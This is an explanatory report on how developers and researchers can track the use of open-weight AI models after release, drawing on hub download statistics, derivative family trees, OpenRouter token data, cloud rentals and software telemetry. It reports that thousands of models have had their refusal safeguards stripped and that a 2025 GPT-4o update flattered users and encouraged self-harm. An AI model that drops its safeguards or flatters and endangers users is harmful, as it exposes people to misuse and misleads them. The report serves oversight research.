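# Monitoring how open-weight AI models are used after release

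## What does a developer lose sight of when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. To run a language model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text, one fragment at a time. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can do this without help from the company that trained the model. Well-known open-weight models include Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call such models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training data or much of the code that produced the weights.

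Monitoring a released model means finding out where its copies go and what people do with them. Developers usually publish weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models for others to download. Monitoring is difficult because nothing people do with the weights after downloading them has to involve the developer.

### From upload to finished product

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer uploads a language model's weights to a hub, and a software firm in Nairobi downloads them. The hub can record the download because its servers deliver the files, but the developer typically sees only that the download count has risen by one. The firm then copies the files to a second machine and gives them to a business partner on a portable drive. Neither copy involves an outside server, and nobody outside the two firms learns of them.

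Next the firm makes a derivative, a model produced by changing another one. It might train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), perhaps questions and answers about farming in Swahili. It might merge the weights with another model's, or compress them by storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The public can find the derivative if the firm uploads it to the hub, but otherwise it is as invisible as the private copy.

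In self-hosted use, the firm runs the model on computers it owns or rents. In hosted use, it pays a company to run the model on its own machines and answer requests over the internet. Every request passes through the host's computers, so the host can count the requests and, where its terms allow, read them. The original developer is not a party to the contract between the firm and the host. Finally, the firm builds a phone app around the model, with its own name and logo and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. A farmer who types in a question may never learn which model produced the answer.

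| Step | Who can observe it | What the original developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a hub | Everyone | Everything |
| Download | The hub | A total, and names if it made people register first |
| Private copy | The people who make and receive it | Nothing |
| Derivative uploaded to a hub | Anyone who looks, though the uploader may not name the parent model | The same as the public |
| Derivative kept private | Its maker | Nothing |
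| Self-hosted use | The user; a cloud company knows that it has rented out a machine | Nothing, unless the user's software sends usage data to the developer |
| Hosted use | The host: its customers, the number of requests, possibly their text | What the host shares, or everything if the developer is itself the host |
| Finished product | The product's maker and, in part, its users | What the maker publishes or tells the developer |

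The person who changes a model is often not the person who uses it, which matters for tracing misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.AI, sorts possible users into four groups, from ordinary users who run a model unchanged to well-resourced organisations with computing power comparable to a developer's. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then run without any skill. Even a complete list of the people who downloaded the original would miss these users. The framework also notes that the largest models take substantial computing power to run and retrain. That should push more of their use towards hosts, which can keep records.

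### What the developer of a closed model keeps

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models, stresses that the developer can enforce its usage policies because it controls the points of access. The developer can check who its customers are, log what they ask, and ban accounts.

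A developer that keeps a model's weights private can also withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper appeared. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they already had.

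Even the developer of a closed model sees only requests and answers, not what users do next. When another company builds a product on the API, the developer may know that company but none of its customers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an example from Anthropic, whose tool Clio summarises large numbers of conversations with its models. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio cannot settle what a user intended by a request. So a developer that publishes weights gives up a central record of requests and the power to act on it, but it would not have known all the consequences even if it had kept the model closed.

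Some developers delay this loss of visibility by opening access in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first in 2026, then widened access through an API, and released the weights once safety evaluations were complete. During the API stage, a developer can watch for uses it did not foresee. But those users know they can be watched, and anyone who wants to avoid that can wait for the weights.

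### Five questions

"How are people using the model?" is really several questions, and different people hold the answers:

1. Who holds a copy of the model or of a derivative?
2. How much do people run it?
3. Who runs it?
4. For what purpose?
5. With what harm?

Knowing who holds a copy of a model seldom tells a developer how much the model is used, who uses it or for what purpose. A laboratory may download a model and never run it, while a hosting company with a single copy may answer millions of requests a day. When a model is hosted, the holder of the copy and the user are by definition different people. Purpose is even harder to determine, because people with opposite aims can make identical requests. A request to find the weak point in a program may come from the engineer who has to repair it or from someone who wants to break in.

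Harm mostly happens away from the computer that ran the model, so an investigator usually has to start from the victim and work backwards to connect a fraud or a fake image to a particular model. Many people with harmful purposes also achieve nothing. The developer of a closed model can use its logs to answer the second question almost exactly and the third and fourth in part, but the logs help little with the fifth. It is fairer to compare methods of monitoring open-weight models with these logs than with complete knowledge.

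### Why anyone wants to know

Misuse is the most common reason given for monitoring open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer that cannot observe how its model is used cannot tell when a pattern of abuse begins. Tse and colleagues add that it also cannot trace a particular case to its source. Lawmakers and platforms lack this information too, so they have to decide where to intervene without knowing where most misuse occurs.

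The developer also does not know whom to warn if researchers find a flaw in a widely copied model. Car manufacturers keep lists of owners for this purpose. A correction to the model helps only those who hear of it and choose to install it. Tse and colleagues warn that a fault in one popular base model can spread through a large share of the products built on it.

A developer's licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can hardly enforce those terms against people it cannot identify. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that the restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over when people upload derivatives of it.

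Arguing for open release requires evidence of use just as much as arguing against it does. Casper and colleagues list cost-benefit analysis among the things that scattered, unrecorded use makes harder. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the government build up its capacity to monitor risks before it considered restricting release. Benefits may be harder to count than harms, which at least sometimes lead someone to complain. Among the advantages of open weights, Tse and colleagues name use in places without a reliable internet connection, on-site use where sensitive data must not leave the premises, and adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect. The first two leave almost no trace. For example, a clinic that runs a model offline to keep its patients' records in the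 building sends no data about that use to anyone.

Supporters of open release often say it shares the benefits of AI with poorer countries. Tse and colleagues write about bridging the digital divide and spreading the capacity to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. This resembles the language of aid, so it is reasonable to ask what people ask donors of food or medicine: whether the goods arrived, whether the intended recipients used them, and whether someone sold them on. Weapons exporters face stricter versions of these questions. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer that publishes weights does not choose its recipients and a copy takes nothing away from the original. But a developer that claims to have helped people in poorer countries needs evidence of how the model was used there, and a record of publication does not provide it.

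### What developers say about tracking

Developers say very little publicly. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards (a model's published documentation) of widely used open-weight models. Using Hugging Face statistics from 15 October 2025, they identified the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released general-purpose models that year, and selected each one's most downloaded model or family. They also included a group of image and video generators that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes (six according to their table, five according to their text). For every model, they recorded whether the documentation discussed each of five kinds of safeguard.

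Reports for six of the ten text models included at least a sentence on removing unsafe material from the training data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after hostile retraining. No report in either group mentioned what the paper calls model provenance, meaning methods for identifying a model and how people have changed it since release. These methods include watermarks and fingerprints, which are traits that let someone recognise a model or its output later.

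The survey establishes only that, up to October 2025, the developers of the most downloaded models did not publicly claim to have equipped them for tracing. It cautions that "no mention" does not mean "not implemented", and that developers may use such methods without documenting them or may find that none works well enough. Technical reports also tend to appear at or near release, so they are unlikely to contain news about use. Provenance methods can identify a model, but they do not show how many people use it or for what purposes.

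The official guidance in AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) covers the monitoring of individual AI systems. It deliberately leaves out measuring adoption and how models spread, which are the first two of the five questions for an open-weight model. The report draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 and its review of 87 papers on monitoring AI systems in use. It lists the downstream effects of open-weight models among the barriers to monitoring, and quotes a participant who called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". It also repeats an earlier finding that developers of both open and closed models do not know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them collect that information and pass it on.

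Meta, which has released many open-weight models, lists "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring of models" as one of three areas for continued research in version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026. Tse and colleagues cite the framework as an acknowledgement by developers that monitoring of open-weight models is underdeveloped, but Meta's wording concerns models in general. Meta's commitment to watch for malicious cyber use covers its own products. For open releases, it focuses on pre-release tests that assume an adversary will retrain the model, which makes sense for a company that expects to see little of how the model is used afterwards.

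Tse and colleagues propose that developers rely on indirect signals. A developer can study abuse of comparable closed models, examine the derivatives that people upload publicly, and share warnings and incident reports with others. They concede that these measures do not fully make up for the lost visibility. Abuse recorded on a closed model can show what kinds of misuse people attempt, but not how often they attempt them with a private copy. The people whom a closed developer has banned are also among those with the most reason to obtain a private copy.

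## What do download counts and model-hub records show?

Every model's page on Hugging Face shows a download count for the past month, which is the number of requests for certain files, not the number of users. The hub's records are still some of the best public evidence of which models people download, what they turn them into and, sometimes, what they want them for.

Those records cover a large and fast-growing collection. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported that in August 2023 the hub had over 300,000 model repositories (online folders that hold a model's files). It described the hub as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many laboratories distribute their work there. By November 2026, security researcher Düzgün had examined 3.27 million public repositories on the site, according to a Russian-language news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить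 троян* (2026).

### How Hugging Face counts a download

The weights of a large model can fill dozens of files, and its repository may contain several versions in different formats. If the hub counted every file, one person fetching one model might register as fifty downloads. To avoid this, Hugging Face's servers count only requests for particular files, by default a small settings file called config.json, according to *Models Download Stats*, a page of its technical documentation. The server records the request as it delivers the file, so the user's computer sends no extra information.

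This method can still overcount. It includes HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without downloading it, so software that only checks for a newer version can add a download. The hub also counts every file in GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. Copying a whole repository with eight GGUF files therefore adds eight downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the company counts all dataset files fetched from one internet address within five minutes as a single download, but its rule for models doesn't group requests this way.

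Download counts can also be too low. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero* points out that a program can fetch the weights without requesting the counted file, so the download is not recorded. In 2026, users in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, noticed that some all-time totals had fallen. They could not tell whether Hugging Face was correcting old errors or had introduced a new one.

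Some people deliberately inflate download and like counts. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer identified a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. Anyone who followed the repository's installation instructions got software that stole passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported that the repository had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer considered "almost certainly artificially inflated". These figures helped make the fake look trustworthy, and the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026).

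### What the hub passes on to the developer

Besides the public total, organisations on Hugging Face's paid plans can see daily downloads for each of their models, though these figures include repeat downloads by the same user. Customers on the Enterprise Plus plan can also buy a log with one line for every request, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Each line gives the time, the model, the country, the region or city, and the text that the requesting software uses to identify itself. It also contains a code that stands for the user's account or, if the user has not logged in, for the internet address.

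The developer cannot turn this code back into a name or an address. But the same user produces the same code each time, so the developer can estimate how many different accounts and addresses downloaded a model. The developer can also distinguish automated programs from people using a web browser. This would give a much better picture of who holds a copy than the public total, but it would still contain errors. Thousands of people at a university may share one address, and one person may use several. When someone downloads a model to a rented computer, the log records the location of the data centre, which may be on a different continent from the user.

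Hugging Face itself sees more than it passes on, because it has to receive an account name or address before replacing it with a code. A company checking on its own staff gets less detail than a developer does. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that administrators can see how much data each member of their organisation downloaded and when they last did so, but not which models.

### From downloads to users

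Download counts can differ greatly from the number of people who use a model. If 1,000 automated systems, such as test programs that start from an empty machine every morning, each download a model once a day, they add 30,000 downloads in a 30-day month, possibly without anyone reading the output. A company that downloads the same model once and installs it on a server for 10,000 employees adds only one download.

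Some downloads come from automated software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Each round of vLLM's automated tests downloads OPT-125M, a small language model that few people now have any reason to use. More generally, the paper finds that models from before 2023 receive a disproportionate share of downloads because outdated software keeps loading them.

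The same caution applies to the three million or more monthly downloads that Casper and colleagues report for gpt-oss-120b. That total could come from three million people fetching the model once each, 100,000 machines fetching it daily, or a thousand systems each requesting it a hundred times a day. The first explanation is less likely because the model has roughly 120 billion weights, about 300 times as many as the median model downloaded in 2025, and few private computers can run it. Automated systems and repeat requests by professional users probably account for much of the total, but this can't be confirmed from the total alone.

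The figure also doesn't set an upper limit on the number of users, because it leaves out hosted use, private copies and compressed versions in other people's repositories. Adding up the monthly totals would not give the number of copies in existence, because the same machines may download the model again each month. The figure can be used to compare similar models. If gpt-oss-120b has ten times the downloads of a model of similar size, age and purpose, it is probably the more popular of the two, provided that neither has an unusual number of automated downloads.

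### Whose models people download

Longpre and colleagues had better data than the public does. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. In the example above, this rule would cut the 30,000 monthly downloads to 30 if all the automated systems shared one account, but would change nothing if each system counted as a separate user.

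The team also left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads, so most published models get very few downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads. Paid annotators added details that the hub's records often lack for a smaller group of 2,875 models. This group included the 200 most popular models in each week and made up about half of all downloads.

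In most of its analyses, the team counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because software keeps loading old models. This removes much automated traffic, but also real use of older models, such as a hospital's continued reliance on a text classifier from 2021.

The table shows where the makers of the downloaded models come from. It credits each model to whoever uploaded it, even if someone else trained the original.

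| Maker of the model | Share of downloads, June 2020 to August 2025 | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without an affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

The best-known result is that China overtook the United States in downloads, mostly because of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which together received 14% of recent downloads. Before late 2022, three American companies (Google, Meta and OpenAI) held between 40% and 60%. But 57.6% of recent downloads went to individuals and online groups with no country listed in the data, so the comparison between China and the United States covers only part of the market. The countries are also those of the models' makers, so a developer can't use these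 data to see whether its model reaches users in Kenya or Bangladesh. It could learn more from its own request logs, if it paid for them.

The account with the largest share of recent downloads, 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for a program that runs them on personal computers. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for over a fifth. A developer that checks only its own model's page misses all of these downloads. Longpre and colleagues therefore reran some of their analyses, crediting each download of a repackaged version to the model it was made from.

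The paper also reports that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. So most downloads are still of small models that run on ordinary machines, and a minority of well-equipped users downloads the very large ones. The paper describes download figures as "at best proxies for real usage" and recommends using them to study broad trends and relative popularity.

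### Counting derivatives

Crediting a derivative's downloads to the original model requires knowing which model it came from. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can add a label with the name of its parent and how they changed it, for example by fine-tuning or compression. Anyone can use these labels to draw a family tree of models.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how models descend from one another across the entire hub, using the labels and documentation of 1.86 million models collected through its public interface. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 known derivatives. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, but the tree still reached five generations. Elsewhere on the hub, the paper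 found lines of descent nearly 40 generations long.

These records give developers useful information that is easy to get. They show how many people have adapted a model, and the labels for task and language suggest what they adapted it for. Some of the results weaken claims about the benefits of openness. Large base models tend to be labelled with many languages, while the models fine-tuned from them are labelled with one or a few, and the shift is overwhelmingly towards English. People do adapt models to neglected languages, but the labels indicate that this is not the main trend.

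High download counts for models associated with sexual content don't always indicate harmful use. The most downloaded model in the snapshot detects explicit images, and websites presumably use it to filter what their users post. It would still appear near the top of the list if someone searched the hub's records for sexual terms.

The trees include only the links that uploaders declare. If someone fine-tunes Granite without naming it as the parent, Granite's tree omits that model and everything others later build on it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that many related models have no recorded link, and that different-sized versions from the same developer appear as separate families. Researchers can identify some undeclared parents by comparing the models themselves. Private derivatives are also missing, and a firm that has adapted a model to its own customer records has good reason not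 to upload the result.

Model makers also tend to write less about a model's purpose the further it is from the original developer. About two-thirds of the models had a model card. A parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards that contained phrases such as "automatically generated".

### What the records reveal about misuse

Sometimes a model's label on a hub shows what it is for. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for models made to produce deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. They began with Civitai, a hub popular with makers of image models, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 it had 34,439 models with this tag, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths of these models were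 LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change what a base model produces and take little computing power to make.

Not all of the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Civitai's records also show that 2,804 accounts uploaded these models. About half of the accounts uploaded only one, but a single account uploaded 975.

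Next, the researchers examined variants of two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models and labelled each by hand. About 2,080 were for deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Of the deepfake models, 1,884 were on Civitai (18% of the models examined there) and 197 were on Hugging Face (4%). The two sites' download counts are not directly comparable, because Civitai reports a lifetime total and Hugging Face a monthly one.

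The dates may be the most useful part for a developer. Uploads with the "Celebrity" tag jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai targeted identifiable people. Anyone who read the names of new uploads could have seen this happening within weeks, without access to users' computers.

The authors could not count the images made with these models. One download might lead to thousands of images or none. They chose not to run any of the models, so they could not confirm what the models produced. They also relied on uploaders to apply the "Celebrity" tag correctly. Their totals leave out models that people exchange privately, which is how the authors expect the worst material, including child abuse images, to circulate. The study therefore gives a minimum for the number of such models on offer and an approximate measure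 of interest in them.

For language models, the closest equivalent is a derivative from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one widely used method, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News). The whole hub grew less than threefold between the end of 2024 and late 2026, so its general growth explains only a small part of this increase. Easier methods explain more of it, because software can now do in minutes what once required a specialist. One enthusiast can upload many altered models in an afternoon, so the number of models may have grown faster than the number of people who make or want them.

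The existence of a model that never refuses doesn't prove that anyone has used it for harm. Ordinary models sometimes refuse innocent requests, and the WXXI News article quotes specialists who see legitimate uses for models without refusals in cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the programs that remove refusals, argues that AI models are tools, that criminals will use tools as everyone else does, and that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable. Safeguards on American frontier models also hindered Hugging Face when it investigated a breach that involved OpenAI's models, so the company turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

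This defence is a valid objection to counting models as crimes, because a download does not show what the model will be used for. But the growth in numbers shows that people without technical skill can now easily get a model without refusals, which matters for estimating risk. The defence is also much weaker for the models that Hawkins and colleagues found. A general model without refusals has many possible uses, whereas a model trained to depict one woman has few that do not require her consent.

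### What happens when a hub removes a model

Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted by Hawkins and colleagues, prohibits "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", as well as sexual content without such consent. Almost all of the 197 deepfake models on the site probably broke these rules, yet they were still available in December 2024. Users can report a model, and Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the company tends to act on complaints instead of searching for violations. In one clear case, it disabled the fake Privacy Filter, but only after the repository had topped the trending list.

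At the time of the study, Civitai banned sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people but did not explicitly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing harmless sample pictures. Civitai was stricter about child abuse material. It reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making such material and was removing five to ten models a month.

Taking a model down makes it harder for newcomers to find, but existing copies remain. Weidmann is preparing to keep his program available in case hubs start removing the models people make with it.

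Enforcement can also make hub records less reliable. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders already disguise the purpose of sexual deepfake models to stay within the rules, and stricter policing of names and tags would give others a reason to do the same. Studies can miss removed models too. Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so their five-year history of the hub omits any model that Hugging Face had already taken down for abuse, along with its downloads.

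## What can be seen of the models while they run?

A model hub's records end with the download. Three groups can observe some of what happens afterwards: companies that run models for customers, makers of the software that runs them, and security researchers who search the internet for computers that accept requests from strangers. None of them can observe a model running on an offline computer.

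### What hosts and brokers record

A host has to measure every request to charge for it, usually in tokens, which are fragments of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. The host therefore knows which model answered each request, when, how many tokens went in and came out, and which account pays.

Suppose the software firm in Nairobi runs its farming model through a host. The host's log will contain the firm's account and, if the host's terms allow, every farmer's question, but it won't identify the farmers unless the firm passes on their names. So a host can measure almost exactly how much its customers use a model, and may be able to work out what they use it for. The model's developer has no automatic right to this information, although the police may be able to demand it. A developer that hosts its own model, as Z.AI does, has these records only for its own customers.

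Some customers reach hosts through a broker such as OpenRouter. It lets people use one account to choose among hundreds of open-weight and closed models, and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. OpenRouter also publishes the number of tokens each model handles every day, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). Any developer can therefore see for free how much OpenRouter's customers use its model.

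### What OpenRouter's customers use open-weight models for

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, December 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens from about two years of requests. Three of the five authors worked for OpenRouter. They had details such as the time, model, host, number of tokens and whether the model had used other software to complete its task, but not the text of the requests.

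To find out what people wanted, the researchers relied on a separate OpenRouter system that samples about 0.25% of prompts and answers at random. Customers who agree to this analysis get a discount. A Google program reads up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt and suggests topics, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards topics that score below 0.5. The researchers then grouped the remaining topics into broader categories. For instance, their "roleplay" category combines role-playing games, adult content and some kinds of creative dialogue.

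By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter. Roleplay made up about 52% of those tokens, and programming another 15% to 20%. Translation, factual questions and education had smaller shares. Open-weight models may suit roleplay because they often have looser content filters and are easier to customise.

The mix also differed between developers. Roleplay and casual chat often accounted for more than two-thirds of the tokens that DeepSeek's models handled, while programming accounted for 40% to 60% of those that Qwen handled. A developer could not learn this from its download count. Given these figures, DeepSeek could reasonably pay as much attention to testing how its models behave in long fictional conversations as to testing their coding.

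But the 52% is a share of tokens, not people. A language model has no memory of earlier requests, so chat software normally resends the whole conversation with every new message. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, a conversation with 100 exchanges uses about a million tokens (200 + 400 + 600 + ... + 20,000). Someone who asks 100 separate questions of 200 tokens each uses only 20,000. A small number of people in long roleplay sessions could therefore use more tokens than a much larger number who ask short questions.

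The sorting method has weaknesses too, because the program reads only the first thousand characters of a prompt, or roughly 250 tokens of English. According to the paper, programming prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, so the program often reads little more than 1% of such a prompt. In a finished product, those opening characters may be the product maker's standing instructions instead of anything the user wrote.

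The results also reveal very little about misuse. The program identifies topics, so it would probably file a request for a fraudulent email under business writing. People who know their requests are illegal or embarrassing have a good reason to turn down the discount. The random sampling can't correct for this because it only covers customers who agreed to take part.

### How much the picture has changed since 2025

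These results are already old. Use of OpenRouter rose from about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026, according to JDN. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, including 111 trillion from the six Chinese models in that week's top nine. The week's total was about twice what the entire study covered.

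Open-weight models now handle most of OpenRouter's tokens, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a news summary of a Mozilla report. The seven models with the most tokens all had public weights. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing the same report, states that use of the most popular open-weight models grew by more than 90% in June 2026. Growth this fast may have made the 2025 breakdown of purposes out of date.

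Token counts measure computing work quite well, but they are becoming a worse guide to how many people are using the models, so an eighteenfold increase in tokens doesn't mean eighteen times as many users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt had already grown from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025. More people were also using models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and may send dozens of requests after a single instruction.

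### Why OpenRouter's customers are not typical

OpenRouter's data are less "representative" of how people use language models than Aubakirova and colleagues claim. People who want one company's model can usually buy access from that company, so a broker like OpenRouter is most useful to people who compare models, switch often and watch prices. Many of these are software developers. JDN warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market because many businesses deal directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the large cloud companies. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out locally run models and companies' internal systems.

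The effect is clearest for small models. In the OpenRouter data, models with fewer than 15 billion weights lost share to larger ones. But small models are the easiest for people to run on their own machines, so their total use may have risen while their share on OpenRouter fell. The authors mention this possibility, and *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes it the main objection to their finding.

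A comparison with download figures supports the objection. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models. On OpenRouter, however, DeepSeek led the open-weight models in January 2026 with 31% of tokens, followed by Xiaomi with 27%. Much of Qwen's lead in downloads comes from small models, while DeepSeek is best known for very large ones that few people can run without a host. Automated downloads also inflate the totals of small models, so the two rankings would probably differ even if people ran every model the same way.

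Meta's recorded share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Llama may still have been in use there, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so any model outside the top ten counts as zero. About a tenth of the new derivatives on Hugging Face were still based on Llama.

OpenRouter's records also don't reliably show where users live. Aubakirova and colleagues assigned each request to a region by the customer's billing address. By this measure, Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31%. But if a company with a California billing address sells an app in Kenya, its Kenyan users count as North American, and only the company's own records could show where they live.

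### What a cloud company knows about a rented computer

Some customers rent a computer from a cloud company and run the model on it themselves. To bill them, the company has to record who pays, which chips they use, for how long and in which data centre. It doesn't need to know whether they run a model, or which one.

The chip a customer rents gives a clue to which model they are running, because the model has to fit into the chip's memory. At half a byte per weight, gpt-oss-120b's weights alone need about 60 gigabytes, so the model can't fit on a single 24-gigabyte chip. A customer with an 80-gigabyte chip might be running gpt-oss-120b, but might equally be running a smaller model for many users or simulating the weather.

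Some rental companies study how their customers use models. Runpod, which rents out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, says it serves more than 500,000 developers and companies. *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026), a post on Runpod's website, explains that the company used a language model to analyse its logs and sort its customers' use of models. It also looked at which chips customers chose and estimated their locations from their internet addresses. Runpod concluded that Qwen had overtaken Llama as the language model its customers deployed most, and that hardly any used Llama 4, Meta's 2025 release.

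Runpod's post is marketing, and it doesn't explain what the logs contain or how often the sorting was wrong. Its findings do fit the download figures, in which Qwen also leads. If the account is accurate, a company that only rents out computers can identify many of the models running on them and some of the tasks they perform. This is useful for studying misuse, but customers who rented a computer to keep their work private may not welcome it.

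### Usage data from the software that runs the models

Some of the software that runs open-weight models sends usage data, called telemetry, back to its makers. One such program is vLLM, whose automated tests inflate the download count of OPT-125M. vLLM's users range from researchers to large companies, and it runs the models behind Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and some of LinkedIn's AI features.

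When vLLM starts, it sends a record to a server that the project's developers run. The vLLM documentation page *Usage Stats Collection* gives an example record, and the table lists its main entries.

| What vLLM sends | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A random code |
| Cloud company | Google Cloud |
| Chips | Two Nvidia L4 GPUs with about 24 gigabytes of memory each |
| Model architecture | OPTForCausalLM |
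| Compression | None |
| Version of vLLM | 0.3.2 |
| Time | 28 March 2024 |

The program then sends a short signal every ten minutes for as long as it runs, according to vLLM's published source code. The project can use these signals to estimate GPU hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the program runs on them. A machine with two chips that runs the program for a day sends 144 signals and adds 48 GPU hours to the estimate, even if it receives no requests.

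The records have no field for the user's name, the prompts, the answers or the model's name. They identify the model only by its architecture, the general design that determines how the software combines the weights. OPTForCausalLM, for example, covers OPT models of every size and everything people have made from them. A developer with full access to these records could not distinguish its original model from a derivative that never refuses a request, since removing refusals doesn't normally change the architecture. The random code changes each time the program starts, so one machine that restarts every night looks like 30 installations over a month.

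Users can turn off vLLM's reporting by changing a setting or creating a particular file, and they can read everything it sends in a log on their own machine. If a firewall blocks the connection, vLLM keeps running. Criminals have reason to turn reporting off, as do hospitals and banks with strict rules about outgoing data. The records therefore undercount use by an unknown amount, and they are least reliable for the users a developer might most want to know about.

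The project promises to publish summaries of some of the data. In a review of 2024, vLLM (2025) reported that GPU hours had increased about tenfold in six months and that over 20% of installations used compression. It also published charts of use by model architecture and by chip manufacturer. The tenfold increase is better evidence of growth in self-hosted use than a download count, because GPU hours measure running time. But a few very large customers could account for most of the increase.

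Other programs collect similar data. Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for running language models, reports when it starts and stops and sends a signal every 15 minutes, according to the company's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. It sends this data only when run in a Docker container (a common way to package software so that it runs identically on different machines), not when installed directly.

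Telemetry can detect when someone makes a private derivative of a model, which hub records miss. TRL, a Hugging Face program for fine-tuning, sends one signal for each training run. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the signal includes the model's architecture if it is a well-known one, such as Llama or Qwen3, and otherwise lists it as "other". Hugging Face could use these signals to estimate how many people fine-tune Qwen3 models without uploading the result, but not to learn what they trained the models to do.

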